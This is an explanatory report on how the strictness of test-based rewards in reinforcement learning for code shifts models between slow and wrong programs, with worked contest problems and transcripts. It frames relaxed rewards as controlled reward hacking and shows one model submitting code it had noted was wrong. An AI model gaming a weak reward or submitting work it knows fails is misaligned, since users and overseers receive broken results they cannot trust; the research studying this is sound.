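# Verifier strictness in reinforcement learning for code generation: slow programs and wrong programs

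## How automated tests become a training reward

Reinforcement learning for code generation trains language models to write programs that work. The model writes several programs for the same task, and software called the verifier runs each one against a set of tests and returns a number, called the reward. The training procedure then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to read the code, so the method is practical with tens of thousands of tasks. For the same reason, the model learns to write whatever passes the tests, which may not be what the people who wrote the task wanted.

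Much of the research uses problems from programming contests, where people solve small algorithmic puzzles in a limited time. These problems suit automated testing because their requirements are precise and contest sites already have systems for checking solutions.

### How a contest judge works

A contest problem has a statement, limits on the input, a time limit, a memory limit and a worked example or two. *A. Distinct Numbers*, from the large contest site Codeforces, is a very simple one. The program reads a list of n whole numbers and prints how many different values it contains. The list may hold up to 200,000 numbers, each between 1 and a billion, and the program may use up to 2 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. In the one example, the list is 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and the answer is 2.

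Contestants see all of that, but not the hidden tests, which are further inputs that decide whether a submission counts. Kattis' *How judging is done* describes the procedure at another contest site. The judge compiles the program and runs it on the first test. If the program runs too long, uses too much memory or crashes, the verdict is Time Limit Exceeded, Memory Limit Exceeded or Run Time Error, respectively. If it finishes normally, the judge checks the output, and a wrong output gets Wrong Answer. If the output is correct, the judge moves on to the next test. The tests always run in the same order, and judging stops at the first error. A program that passes every test is Accepted.

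The time limit applies to each test separately. Under a 2-second limit, a program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds on three tests never times out, but one that takes 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds fails the second test.

A verdict identifies only the first failure the judge detects. When a program runs out of time, the judge kills it without checking its output, so the program may be wrong as well as slow. A program that gives a wrong answer on the third test might also be too slow on the ninth, which the judge never ran.

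Researchers who study training usually need fewer categories than a contest site does. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, sort submissions into four. A correct program passes every test. A resource-limit failure exceeds the time or memory limit, and a correctness failure gives a wrong answer or crashes within the limits. A format error is an output from which the verifier cannot extract a program, often because the model ran out of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) before it finished. The researchers order the tests by input size and stop at the first failure, so a program that exceeds a resource limit has passed all the earlier tests. Whether it would have given the right answer with more time is unknown.

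### A correct program that is too slow

The obvious way to count distinct values is to keep a list of the values seen so far. For each new number, the program scans that list, and if the number is not there, adds it to the end. This gives the right answer for every possible input. But when all n numbers differ, the list keeps growing, and the scans add up to

$$0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

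comparisons. At n = 100 that is 4,950, which takes no noticeable time. At n = 200,000 it is 19,999,900,000. Programmers call such a program quadratic, written O(n²), because doubling the input roughly quadruples the work.

*Time complexity*, a chapter of the *Competitive Programmer's Handbook*, gives a rule of thumb that a modern computer performs some hundreds of millions of operations per second. At that speed, twenty billion comparisons take more than 20 seconds, and the limit is 2 seconds. The chapter also reports timings for a quadratic program that solves a different problem, finding the largest sum of consecutive values in an array. That program took 0.0 seconds at n = 100 and 5.3 seconds at n = 100,000. Doubling the input quadruples the work, so it would need about 21 seconds at n = 200,000.

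Sorting the numbers first fixes the problem. Equal values are then next to each other, and a single pass through the list can count the places where the value changes. Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, around 3.5 million for the largest list, and the program finishes in a small fraction of a second.

But a large test does not always catch the slow version. Suppose the hidden test has 200,000 numbers but only ten different values. The list of seen values never grows past ten entries, so the program makes at most two million comparisons and passes. To expose the slow program, a test has to be large and contain many different values. Contest organisers know this, and Kattis notes that it sometimes takes a very carefully crafted test to make a bad solution fail.

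### From verdict to reward

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) illustrates common practice. It describes Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter language model that Meta released for research on code generation. To train the model on contest problems, the team gathered about 81,000 problems from contest websites, each with its own tests, and let the model write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning and code per attempt.

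An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it meets three conditions, and −1 if it misses any of them:

- The output contains exactly one tag that marks the end of the model's reasoning.
- The answer after it contains exactly one block of code.
- The code passes all the tests within the time and memory limits.

This reward is binary, meaning it has only two possible values. A program that fails one test out of fifty gets −1, and so does a program that fails all fifty or an output that contains no program. Researchers have also tried a pass-rate reward, equal to the fraction of tests passed. With a binary reward, one failure determines the result, so stopping at the first error, as the contest judge does, matters only when someone wants to know why a program failed.

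### One training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, given the prompt. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. In one training step, the current model generates a group of $N$ attempts at a problem, called rollouts. Zheng and colleagues sample 16 rollouts per problem, as do Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. The verifier runs the tests on each rollout and returns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$.

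The procedure then compares each reward with the group's average. The difference is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

A popular algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) also divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, with a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

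Finally, the procedure adjusts the weights θ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to attempt $y_i$ on problem $x$. A positive advantage pushes that probability up and a negative one pushes it down. (Practical versions add a cap on how far one batch of attempts can move the model.) The whole attempt shares one verdict. If a program has the right algorithm and a slip in its last line, the push downwards covers the algorithm as well as the slip.

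The table works this out for groups of 16, with rewards of 1 and −1.

| Attempts that pass | Group mean | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Pass, divided by σ | Fail, divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.875 | +1.875 | −0.125 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.875 | +0.125 | −1.875 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
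| 16 | +1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

When all the rewards in a group are equal, whether the model solved the problem every time or never, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The CWM team skips these groups. On hard problems, this wastes many attempts. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, about 85% of its groups of 16 will contain no success.

Dividing by σ gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Without the division, the sizes of the advantages in a group with a single success add up to 3.75, less than a quarter of the 16 for an evenly split group. With it, they add up to 7.75, almost half of the total for an evenly split group. The CWM team call this a difficulty bias and leave the division out. Whether the reward values are 1 and −1 or 1 and 0 matters much less. With 1 and 0, the plain advantages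 are half as large, and dividing by σ removes even that difference.

Li and colleagues also use a leave-one-out method, which compares each reward with the average reward of the other attempts in the group. For a group of 16, this multiplies every plain advantage by 16/15, so no sign changes. CWM weights the mean by length because long attempts fail more often, and this changes the relative sizes of the advantages. For example, if a passing attempt has 10,000 tokens and a failing one has 30,000, the ordinary mean is 0 and the advantages are +1 and −1. The length-weighted mean is −0.5, so the advantages become +1.5 and −0.5, and the push up and the push down balance when counted over all 40,000 tokens.

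The tests affect these formulas only through the rewards, but changing which tests count can reverse what the model learns from a program. Suppose that 16 attempts at the distinct-values problem include four that sort, six that use the slow scan and six that give wrong answers. Under a relaxed reward, which requires only the tests with small inputs to pass, ten attempts succeed and the mean reward is 0.25. The slow programs get an advantage of +0.75, the same as the fast ones. Under a strict reward, which requires every test to pass, including the largest, only the four sorting programs succeed. The mean reward drops to −0.5, and the slow programs get an advantage of −0.5, the same as the wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues built a series of rewards between these two by raising the largest input size that counts.

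If all 16 attempts had used the slow scan, neither reward would have had any effect. A strict verifier can give a fast program a higher reward only if the model writes one.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier tests a program on a finite number of inputs, but the problem requires a correct answer for every input the statement allows, within the time and memory limits. A verifier can accept a program that does not meet these requirements (a false positive) or reject one that does (a false negative).

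The slow scan that passes small tests is a slow positive, a false positive that gives correct answers but is too slow for some inputs the problem allows. Other false positives give wrong answers on inputs the tests don't cover. False negatives often occur because a test's expected output is wrong, or because the problem allows several correct answers and the verifier accepts only one.

Two ratios describe how reliable a verifier is. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 submissions to some set of problems.

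| | Meets the requirements | Does not meet them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 285 | 95 (false positives) | 380 |
| Verifier rejects | 15 (false negatives) | 605 | 620 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted programs that are good, here 285 / 380 = 75%. Recall is the share of good programs that the verifier accepts, here 285 / 300 = 95%. Adding tests to a suite can only turn acceptances into rejections. If the new tests are sound, they remove false positives and precision rises. If some are faulty, those tests also reject good programs, and recall falls.

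Precision depends on the programs as well as on the tests. On harder problems, where only 100 of the 1,000 submissions are good, the same verifier with the same error rates accepts 95 good programs and about 122 bad ones, so precision falls to 44%. A test suite that looks decent on easy problems can therefore reward mostly bad programs on hard ones.

Measuring a verifier's precision and recall requires knowing which programs meet the requirements. In practice, researchers rely on a more trusted check, such as a larger test suite or the contest site's verdict, so their figures are only as accurate as that check.

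In training, a false positive receives the full reward. Its advantage is positive whenever another attempt in the group fails, so the model becomes more likely to write programs like it. A false negative makes the model less likely to write programs like the correct one that was rejected.

### Three things called coverage

"Good coverage" can mean any of three things, and a test suite can score well on one and badly on the others.

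Two measures of a test suite are the number of tests and the share of the code they execute, a standard measure in software engineering. Branch coverage, for example, counts how many of the possible outcomes of the program's decisions occur at least once during testing. The main decision in the slow scan is whether the new number is already in the list. The five-number example from the problem statement triggers both outcomes, so it reaches full branch coverage of that decision. But neither that example nor a thousand more tests with n = 100 would reveal that the program is too slow.

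The tests also need to cover a range of input sizes. When the task is to count the distinct values in a list, one test with 200,000 different numbers exposes the slow scan. But a program that ignores the values and prints n, the length of the list, would pass that test because none of the numbers repeat. The small example catches this program, since it has five numbers but only two distinct values.

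Zheng and colleagues use "coverage" to refer to input sizes, as does the rest of this report. Their coverage threshold is the largest test input that counts towards the reward. This is a rough measure because a long input can still be easy, as with the 200,000 numbers that take only ten values.

### LiveCodeBench

To compare models after training, researchers need problems the models have not seen. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of problems from three contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem carries its release date, so an evaluation can use only problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. The 2024 edition had 511 problems, with about 17 tests each. By Li and colleagues' count, it had grown to 880 problems in version 5 and 1,055 in version 6. Zheng and colleagues evaluate mainly on the version 5 problems from August 2024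 to February 2025.

The benchmark sorts its problems by difficulty, and the 2024 edition had 182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard ones. For LeetCode problems, it uses the site's own labels. AtCoder and Codeforces give numerical ratings, which Jain and colleagues divided into the same three levels. On AtCoder, easy means a rating below 200, medium 200 to 400, and hard 400 to 500.

The label "hard" is relative, because Jain and colleagues left out the most difficult contest problems. They took AtCoder problems only from the beginners' contests, dropped those rated above 500, and used only the two lower divisions of Codeforces. They wanted problems on which the results of 2024's models would differ, and nearly all of those models would have failed the most difficult ones.

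The benchmark's verifier can have the same weaknesses as any other. AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, and Jain and colleagues use them directly. LeetCode doesn't, so they had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate test inputs. For some recent problems, they also added tests that submissions had failed on LeetCode's own judge. They left out problems with several acceptable answers because a plain comparison of outputs could not grade them fairly.

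The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. With k = 1 it is just the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over problems. For larger k, researchers sample n programs per problem, count the c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn without replacement from the n samples all fail. If 2 of 10 sampled programs pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. A timeout and a wrong answer lower pass@k by the same amount, so two models with equal scores can fail in quite different ways.

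## The experiment that varied test strictness step by step

While teaching a model to use tools, Zheng and colleagues at Meta's research lab FAIR ran the same training on two collections of contest problems. Overall pass rates were similar, but training on one collection led to fewer timeouts and more wrong answers. The collections differed in both their problems and their tests, so the team designed an experiment in which only the tests changed. They first posted the results in May 2026.

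### Six rewards from one set of tests

All the training problems come from CodeContestsPlus, a collection whose tests cover a wide range of input sizes. The team measured each test input by its length in characters and defined a family of rewards:

$$R_k(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if program } y \text{ passes every test with an input of at most } 10^k \text{ characters,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

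Here k runs from 2 to 6, and a sixth reward, $R_\infty$, requires every test to pass. $R_2$ is the most relaxed and $R_\infty$ the strictest. The team trained a separate model with each reward.

The distinct-values problem illustrates these thresholds in practice. A random number below a billion usually takes nine digits and a space, so an input of $10^k$ characters holds about $10^{k-1}$ numbers. The table shows how many comparisons the slow scan makes on the largest input that counts, if all the numbers differ.

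| Reward | Numbers in the largest input that counts | Comparisons | Slow scan within 2 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_2$ | 10 | 45 | yes |
| $R_3$ | 100 | 4,950 | yes |
| $R_4$ | 1,000 | 499,500 | yes |
| $R_5$ | 10,000 | about 50 million | yes |
| $R_6$ | 100,000 | about 5 billion | no |
| $R_\infty$ | 200,000 | about 20 billion | no |

So a quadratic program can earn the full reward up to $R_5$. Slower algorithms start failing earlier. A program that checks every group of three numbers in a list needs about 170 million steps for 1,000 numbers and 170 billion for 10,000, so it passes under $R_4$ but fails under $R_5$. A program that tries every possible ordering passes under $R_2$, because ten numbers have only 3,628,800 orderings, but it fails under $R_3$.

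A higher threshold adds both larger tests and more tests, so the sweep alone cannot separate the two effects. The earlier comparison of training collections suggests that test size matters more, because the collection with more tests but few large ones led to more timeouts.

### Why stricter tests should help

The six rewards are nested. Any program that earns a strict reward also earns every more relaxed one:

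$$R_\infty(y) \le R_6(y) \le R_5(y) \le \dots \le R_2(y).$$

If the tests are sound, a stricter reward only removes false positives, which looks like a pure improvement. Other researchers have also treated better tests as a way to get better models. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) argues that reinforcement learning for code depends critically on high-quality test suites, and *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) generates harder tests to make the reward more reliable.

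A simple argument supports this view. Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the probability that a program written by model $\pi$ earns $R_k$. If $J_\infty(\pi) = 1$, then $J_k(\pi) = 1$ for every k, so a model that is perfect under the strict reward is perfect under all six. But a model that is perfect under $R_2$ might time out on every large test. If something similar held for imperfect models, each step up in strictness would give a model that dominates the previous one, with fewer resource-limit failures and no more correctness failures.

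But the argument applies only to perfect models, and the models in this experiment fail most of their attempts at hard problems. $R_\infty$ gives slow and wrong programs the same reward of 0, so two models can get the same average reward with very different proportions of slow and wrong programs among their failures. Nestedness does not determine which proportions training will produce.

### The models and the three settings

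The team used two models. The smaller is Qwen 2.5 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, which they first trained to imitate worked solutions to coding and mathematics problems. The larger is a version of the 32-billion-parameter CWM saved before CWM's own reinforcement learning. They trained the larger model in three settings and the smaller one only in the simplest.

| Setting | Model | What the model can do before it submits | Token limit | Training steps |
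|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reasoning | 7B | Reason in text | 32,768 | 6,000 |
| Pure reasoning | 32B | Reason in text | 32,768 | 8,000 |
| Tool use | 32B | Run Python code, up to 6 times | 65,536 | 8,000 |
| Agentic coding | 32B | Work in a terminal without network access, up to 72 turns | 61,440 | 4,000 |

At each scale and in each setting, all six models start from the same checkpoint and train on the same problems with the same algorithm. Only the coverage threshold differs. The algorithm is GRPO without the division by σ, and it skips groups whose rewards are all equal.

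The original 32B checkpoint did not reliably use the team's tool for running programs on typed input, so the team prepared a new starting checkpoint for the tool-use runs through two rounds of reinforcement learning. After each round, they collected successful attempts and trained the original checkpoint to imitate them. The second round also taught the model to generate large inputs and time its own programs. In that round, a correct solution earned a reward of 1 if the model had used the timing tool and 0.5 if it had used only the other tools. All six tool-use runs therefore began with a model that had practised timing its programs. During the sweep, the reward depended only on the final program.

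The team evaluated every model on LiveCodeBench version 5 with all its tests, including the large ones, and the usual resource limits. A model trained on small inputs was therefore evaluated on the same tests as one trained on all inputs. The evaluation set contains 123 hard problems. (The 2024 edition of the benchmark also had 123, but they are different problems.) In the pure-reasoning setting, each model made ten attempts per problem, so its failure rates on hard problems come from 1,230 outputs.

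Zheng and colleagues describe the setup as a controlled form of reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit gaps in its reward. Reward hacking is usually hard to study because nobody knows exactly what the reward fails to measure. Here the researchers do know, because they removed the tests themselves, and they can put them back for the evaluation. The hacking is mild, though, because a relaxed reward gives no bonus for a slow program and only stops penalising it.

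### Fewer slow programs, more wrong ones

Training runs with identical settings produce somewhat different models, because chance affects which programs the model samples and learns from. To measure this variation, the team repeated the pure-reasoning runs at three thresholds ($10^3$, $10^5$ and all tests) with three random seeds each. The table shows the 32B model's results on hard problems after 6,000 steps, at the lowest and highest of these thresholds. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

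| Outcome on hard problems | Trained on inputs up to 10³ characters | Trained on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-limit failure | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Correctness failure | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |
| Remainder: correct programs and format errors | 45.2% | 42.3% |

Training on all tests halved the share of programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, a drop of about 9 percentage points. It also raised the share that crashed or gave wrong answers by 11.5 points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, but each difference is more than three times the larger of the two standard deviations involved.

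Across the whole benchmark, pass@1 was 61.7% ± 0.5 for the relaxed reward and 61.6% ± 0.2 for the strict one, so this score alone shows no effect from the choice of tests.

The solve rate on hard problems is harder to determine from the seed study, because the remainder includes both correct programs and format errors. In another of the team's tables, a 32B model trained on all tests has a pass@1 of 29.2% on hard problems. If the strict runs in the seed study did about as well, about 13% of their outputs were format errors. The relaxed model's remainder is 2.9 points larger. The difference could come from extra solutions or extra outputs that ran out of tokens. It could also be noise, since the strict model's correctness-failure rate alone varies by 3.3 points between seeds. These results show no sign that the stricter tests helped the model solve more hard problems, and Zheng and colleagues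 conclude that stricter verification does not reliably raise the solve rate.

Two descriptions in the original could confuse readers checking these figures. The appendix uses "stricter filtering" for the condition with inputs up to 10³ characters, but the filter removes tests, so stricter filtering makes the reward more relaxed. The caption above the pass@1 curves describes them as results on hard problems, although 61.7% and 61.6% match the team's figures for the whole benchmark.

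Each trained model can be plotted as a point on a graph, with correctness failures on the horizontal axis and resource-limit failures on the vertical axis. The relaxed model is at (37.5, 17.3), towards the upper left, and the strict one is at (49.0, 8.7), towards the lower right. The models trained at other thresholds fall along a line between these extremes, called the trade-off curve. A model that dominated another would lie below it, to its left, or both, but changing the threshold only moves the model along the curve. Between the two points in the seed study, each percentage-point drop in resource-limit failures comes with a rise of about 1.3 points in correctness failures.

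The seed study covers only pure reasoning, but the same tendency appears in the other settings. For a check described below, the team counted the programs that exceeded resource limits at every threshold:

| Setting | 10² | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10⁶ | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reasoning | 153 | 167 | 157 | 158 | 124 | 104 |
| Tool use | 140 | 139 | 126 | 109 | 99 | 89 |
| Agentic coding | 139 | 131 | 114 | 89 | 80 | 69 |

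The number of attempts per problem varies between settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. From the most relaxed reward to the strictest, the count falls by 32% in pure reasoning, 36% in tool use and 50% in agentic coding. Being able to run and time code does not stop the training tests from affecting a model. The tool-use models had practised timing their programs, but those trained on small inputs still submitted far more slow ones.

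In pure reasoning, the count hardly falls until the threshold reaches a million characters. This fits the arithmetic for the distinct-values problem, where the quadratic program begins to fail at $R_6$. In the other two settings, the decline starts at around $10^4$ characters. With a single set of counts per threshold, it is hard to know whether this difference is real.

### Where and when the trade-off appears

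The trade-off depends on how difficult a problem is for the model. The 32B models show it only on hard problems. The 7B models also show it on medium problems, and the seed study found it in their results on hard problems. The 7B model is considerably weaker. When the team trained it on all tests, its pass@1 was 45.7% on the whole benchmark and 13.7% on hard problems, compared with 61.5% and 29.2% for the 32B model.

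Zheng and colleagues therefore conclude that the trade-off occurs on problems near the limit of a model's ability. A model that nearly always finds a correct and fast program has few slow programs to exchange for wrong ones, or the reverse. The 32B model is in this position on most medium problems, but the 7B model is not. Pass@1 on the full benchmark can look so stable because it averages over many problems where the strictness of the tests makes little difference to what the model writes.

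The comparison across scales also suggests that a quirk of one starting checkpoint is unlikely to be the cause, because Qwen 2.5 and CWM are different models with different training histories. The 7B results vary more between seeds, though, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points in pass@1, compared with 0.5 or less at 32B.

The team also tracked how the six 32B models separated during training. At step 400, all six were unsurprisingly close together on the graph. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, rises gradually over the first 400 steps, so the models had had little chance to change. By step 3,600, they had spread out along a clear curve in order of their thresholds, from most relaxed to strictest. At step 6,400, they were even further apart.

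The difference between the models therefore comes from the reward. It was absent at the start, and the strict model did not catch up within the 8,000 steps of these runs. More training can shift the whole curve towards fewer failures, while the choice of threshold mainly determines where on the curve a model ends up.

### Bugs hidden behind timeouts

These results depend on the labels, and a program labelled as too slow may also be wrong. The relaxed models may write just as many wrong programs as the strict ones, but many of those programs may time out before they give a wrong answer. If so, the trade-off is partly an artefact of how the judge reports failures.

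To test this, Zheng and colleagues took every program labelled as a resource-limit failure and ran it again with 100 times the original time limit. For a problem with a 2-second limit, that is 200 seconds, enough for many quadratic programs to finish. The 104 programs from the strictest pure-reasoning model split as follows:

- 36 passed all the tests, so they were correct and merely slow.
- 3 gave a wrong answer.
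- 9 ran out of memory.
- 51 still ran out of time.
- 5 ended in some other way.

Across the 18 combinations of setting and threshold, between 15.9% and 40.3% of the programs passed when they had more time, and between 4.8% and 14.3% ran out of memory. (The text of the appendix gives the first range as 27% to 40%, but the accompanying table has lower values for tool use.) A contest judge usually does not detect the memory failures because its time limit stops the programs before they fill the memory. These programs would fail even on a much faster computer, so a training signal that treats every timeout as a lack of speed misclassifies them.

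When the extra time did not show whether a program was slow or wrong, the team asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the code and decide whether it was logically correct but naive, or contained a bug. The team collected several answers per program and took the majority. They reclassified the programs Claude judged buggy as correctness failures, along with those that had given wrong answers in the rerun.

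In total, between 5.0% and 31.9% of the original resource-limit failures changed category. None were reclassified as successes, since a program that needs 100 times the allowed time still doesn't meet the requirements. The next table compares the most relaxed and the strictest reward in each setting. The last column is calculated from the team's counts and percentages.

| Setting | Reward | Original resource-limit failures | Relabelled as correctness failures | Remaining |
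|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reasoning | $R_2$ | 153 | 17.6% | 126 |
| Pure reasoning | $R_\infty$ | 104 | 20.2% | 83 |
| Tool use | $R_2$ | 140 | 5.0% | 133 |
| Tool use | $R_\infty$ | 89 | 22.5% | 69 |
| Agentic coding | $R_2$ | 139 | 20.1% | 111 |
| Agentic coding | $R_\infty$ | 69 | 31.9% | 47 |

Hidden bugs make up a smaller share of the relaxed models' timeouts in all three settings, whereas the share should be larger if hidden bugs explained the trade-off. After relabelling, resource-limit failures fall from $R_2$ to $R_\infty$ by 34% in pure reasoning, 48% in tool use and 58% in agentic coding. These drops are larger than before in every setting, though in some only slightly. The trade-off curves redrawn with the new labels have nearly the same shape, shifted a little towards more correctness failures. The team kept the original labels for the main results because rerunning everything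 at each evaluation would have taken too much computation.

The check is fallible because it relied on Claude's reading of the code, rather than a completed run, for more than half of the programs in every combination. In the example above, Claude had to judge 65 of the 104 programs, and its verdicts account for about 18 of the 21 that changed category. A model reading unfamiliar algorithms will sometimes miss a bug or report one that isn't there. But such errors could create the trade-off only if they affected one model's programs far more than the other's. In pure reasoning, Claude would have had to miss some 40 additional bugs in the relaxed model's programs and almost none in the strict model's.

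A more serious gap is that the team re-examined programs labelled as too slow but not those labelled as wrong. A program that fails on a small input never reaches the large ones, so the tests may miss that it is also slow. Some of the strict models' improvement in speed could therefore come from programs that give a wrong answer before they can time out. Rerunning the wrong programs on only the large tests would show how many are also slow.

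### How far the result reaches

The evidence is strongest for the 32B model in pure reasoning, where runs were repeated with different seeds. The tool-use and agentic experiments add breadth but lack that repetition. All the evidence comes from one research group, which used public models, training problems and benchmarks but did not release its training code or trained checkpoints. Repeating the whole sweep would take a lot of compute. The group reports that the six-threshold runs used about 123,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, more than half of them for pure reasoning at 32B. The 7B sweep used only about 3,600, so it is the obvious place for an outside group to start.

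In a later paper, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues used the same 32B model to study a training method aimed at faster programs. On LiveCodeBench, the resulting model won up to 83% of speed comparisons with a model trained the standard way. Its rate of complexity-class improvements, such as replacing a quadratic algorithm with one that takes n log n steps, was 14%, compared with 28% for humans. This confirms that training can make the model's programs faster, but it is not an independent replication of the trade-off, because the research groups overlap and the paper addresses a different question.

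Length in characters is also an imperfect measure of how demanding a test is, because some long inputs are easy and some short ones are hard. For example, if a problem asks whether a number is prime, the input 1000000007 has only ten characters and so counts even under $R_2$, yet a program that tries every smaller number as a divisor needs about a billion divisions. The relaxed reward therefore penalises some slow programs. Such mismatches make the six rewards more alike than one would expect from their thresholds. This would probably weaken the trade-off rather than produce it, so the effect may be larger than measured if the tests were ordered by a better measure of difficulty.

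All the problems come from programming contests, where each problem has a known time limit and test inputs come in many sizes. Ordinary software work has no equally convenient scale of strictness. Zheng and colleagues note that a similar experiment on software-engineering tasks or code for graphics processors would first need an ordered measure of strictness, such as the strength of a test suite or how much slowness it tolerates.

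The models are also much weaker than the best models of 2026. If the trade-off does appear mainly on problems near the limit of a model's ability, a stronger model should show it on harder problems than these, and might show little of it on LiveCodeBench, which leaves out the hardest contest problems. The change in results from 7B to 32B fits that prediction, but two model sizes are not enough to establish it.

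## Two contest problems followed move by move, and why the failures trade places

The failure rates in the strictness sweep show that wrong programs replaced slow ones. Zheng and colleagues also printed transcripts from the tool-use setting, which give some idea of what the models did differently while working on a problem. In this setting, a model can make up to six tool calls before it submits. The relaxed model had trained under $R_2$, which counts only inputs of up to 100 characters, and the strict model under $R_\infty$, which counts every test. After 3,600 training steps, each model made five attempts per problem.

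The team chose two hard problems on which the results differed, and printed one attempt per model for each. These cases can show how the trade-off might arise, but not how often it arises this way.

### Falling Bars

A grid has H rows and W columns and contains N horizontal bars. At each time step, the bars take turns in numerical order, and a bar moves down one row if all the cells directly below it are empty. The program must print the row of each bar after $10^{100}$ steps, by which time everything has settled. H, W and N can each be as large as 200,000. The worked example has four bars on a 4-by-4 grid, with each bar's number in the cells it covers:

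```
        start      end
row 1   . 1 1 1    . . . .
row 2   3 3 . 4    . 1 1 1
row 3   . 2 2 .    3 3 . .
row 4   . . . .    . 2 2 4
```

The correct output is 2, 4, 3, 4, because bar 1 ends in row 2, bar 2 in row 4, and so on.

The simplest program simulates the fall directly, moving the bars down one row at a time until a full pass moves nothing. This is easy to get right but slow, since a bar that falls 1,000 rows needs 1,000 moves.

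A faster program places each bar once. For every column, it stores the highest cell where a bar has landed, and it drops each new bar to just above the highest obstacle in its way. This works only if everything that starts below a bar has already landed, so the program must process the bars from the bottom row up.

Both models began with the fast method and made the same mistake of handling the bars in reverse numerical order (4, 3, 2, 1) instead of by starting row. In the example, bar 3 then falls before bar 2 and passes through it to land in row 4. Bar 2 lands on top of bar 3 in row 3, and the output is 2, 3, 4, 4. The table shows what each model tried next, with the output on the example.

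| Tool call | Relaxed model | Output | Strict model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast method, reverse order | 2, 3, 4, 4 | Fast method, reverse order | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 2 | Small changes | 2, 3, 4, 4 | Different array indexing | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 3 | Small changes | 2, 3, 4, 4 | Same code, checked against the expected answer | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 4 | Forward order, other bars held at their starting rows | 2, 1, 1, 1 | Simpler data structure, reverse order | 2, 3, 4, 4 |
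| 5 | Direct simulation | 2, 4, 3, 4 | Records a different row for each landed bar | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 6 | Simulation with 200,000 random bars | crash | Undoes the last change | 2, 3, 4, 4 |

The relaxed model switched from the fast method to the simulation, which printed the right answer. The large test then crashed. The model attributed the crash to overlapping bars in its random input and submitted the simulation. It passed all the hidden tests, and so did the model's other four attempts.

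The strict model used all six calls for versions of the fast method. Because of an extra bug, its first program never recorded bars that had landed on the floor, so every bar fell to row 4. The fourth call removed that bug but still processed the bars in the wrong order. In its reasoning before submitting, the model wrote that bar 2 should be in row 4 rather than row 3, but submitted the program anyway. All five of its attempts gave wrong answers. Sorting the bars by starting row would have fixed the program from the fourth call.

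That program isn't reliably fast either. It visits every column under each bar, so 200,000 bars that each span 200,000 columns would take 40 billion steps. The strict model's first version used a segment tree, a data structure that can find the highest obstacle across a range of columns in around 18 steps, but the model dropped the tree while debugging. A judge that stops at the first wrong answer would never detect the slowness.

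### Should the simulation have passed?

The problem's limits allow a very slow case for the simulation. Suppose the grid has 200,000 rows and 200,000 columns, and the top row is full of bars one cell wide. Each of the 200,000 bars falls 199,999 rows, for a total of about $4 \times 10^{10}$ moves. At a few hundred million operations per second, this takes more than a minute, and the models wrote in Python, which is considerably slower.

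A test like this would almost certainly have stopped the program, so LiveCodeBench's tests for this problem are probably too lenient, and the relaxed model's success is probably a slow positive. This is an inference from the stated limits, not a result of the experiment.

One problem is not enough to tell how often gaps in the evaluation tests let slow programs pass. If it happens often, it would inflate the relaxed models' solve rate more than the strict models', because the relaxed models write more slow programs. Strict training could then have a real advantage despite the nearly equal solve rates in the main result.

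### Largest Palindrome Divisible by K

The program must print the largest n-digit palindrome (a number that reads the same in both directions) divisible by k, where n is at most 100,000 and k is from 1 to 9. For n = 3 and k = 5, the answer is 595. This is one of the examples in Doocs' *3260. Find the Largest Palindrome Divisible by K*, a web page with the problem statement and solutions.

The brute-force program starts with the largest palindrome, 99…9, and works down through the palindromes until it finds a multiple of k. With k = 5, it checks 41 palindromes for n = 3 but would never finish for n = 100,000. A multiple of 5 ends in 0 or 5, and a palindrome that ends in 0 would start with 0, which the problem does not allow. The answer therefore starts with 5, and the program must first go through all $4 \times 10^{49{,}999}$ palindromes that start with 9, 8, 7 or 6.

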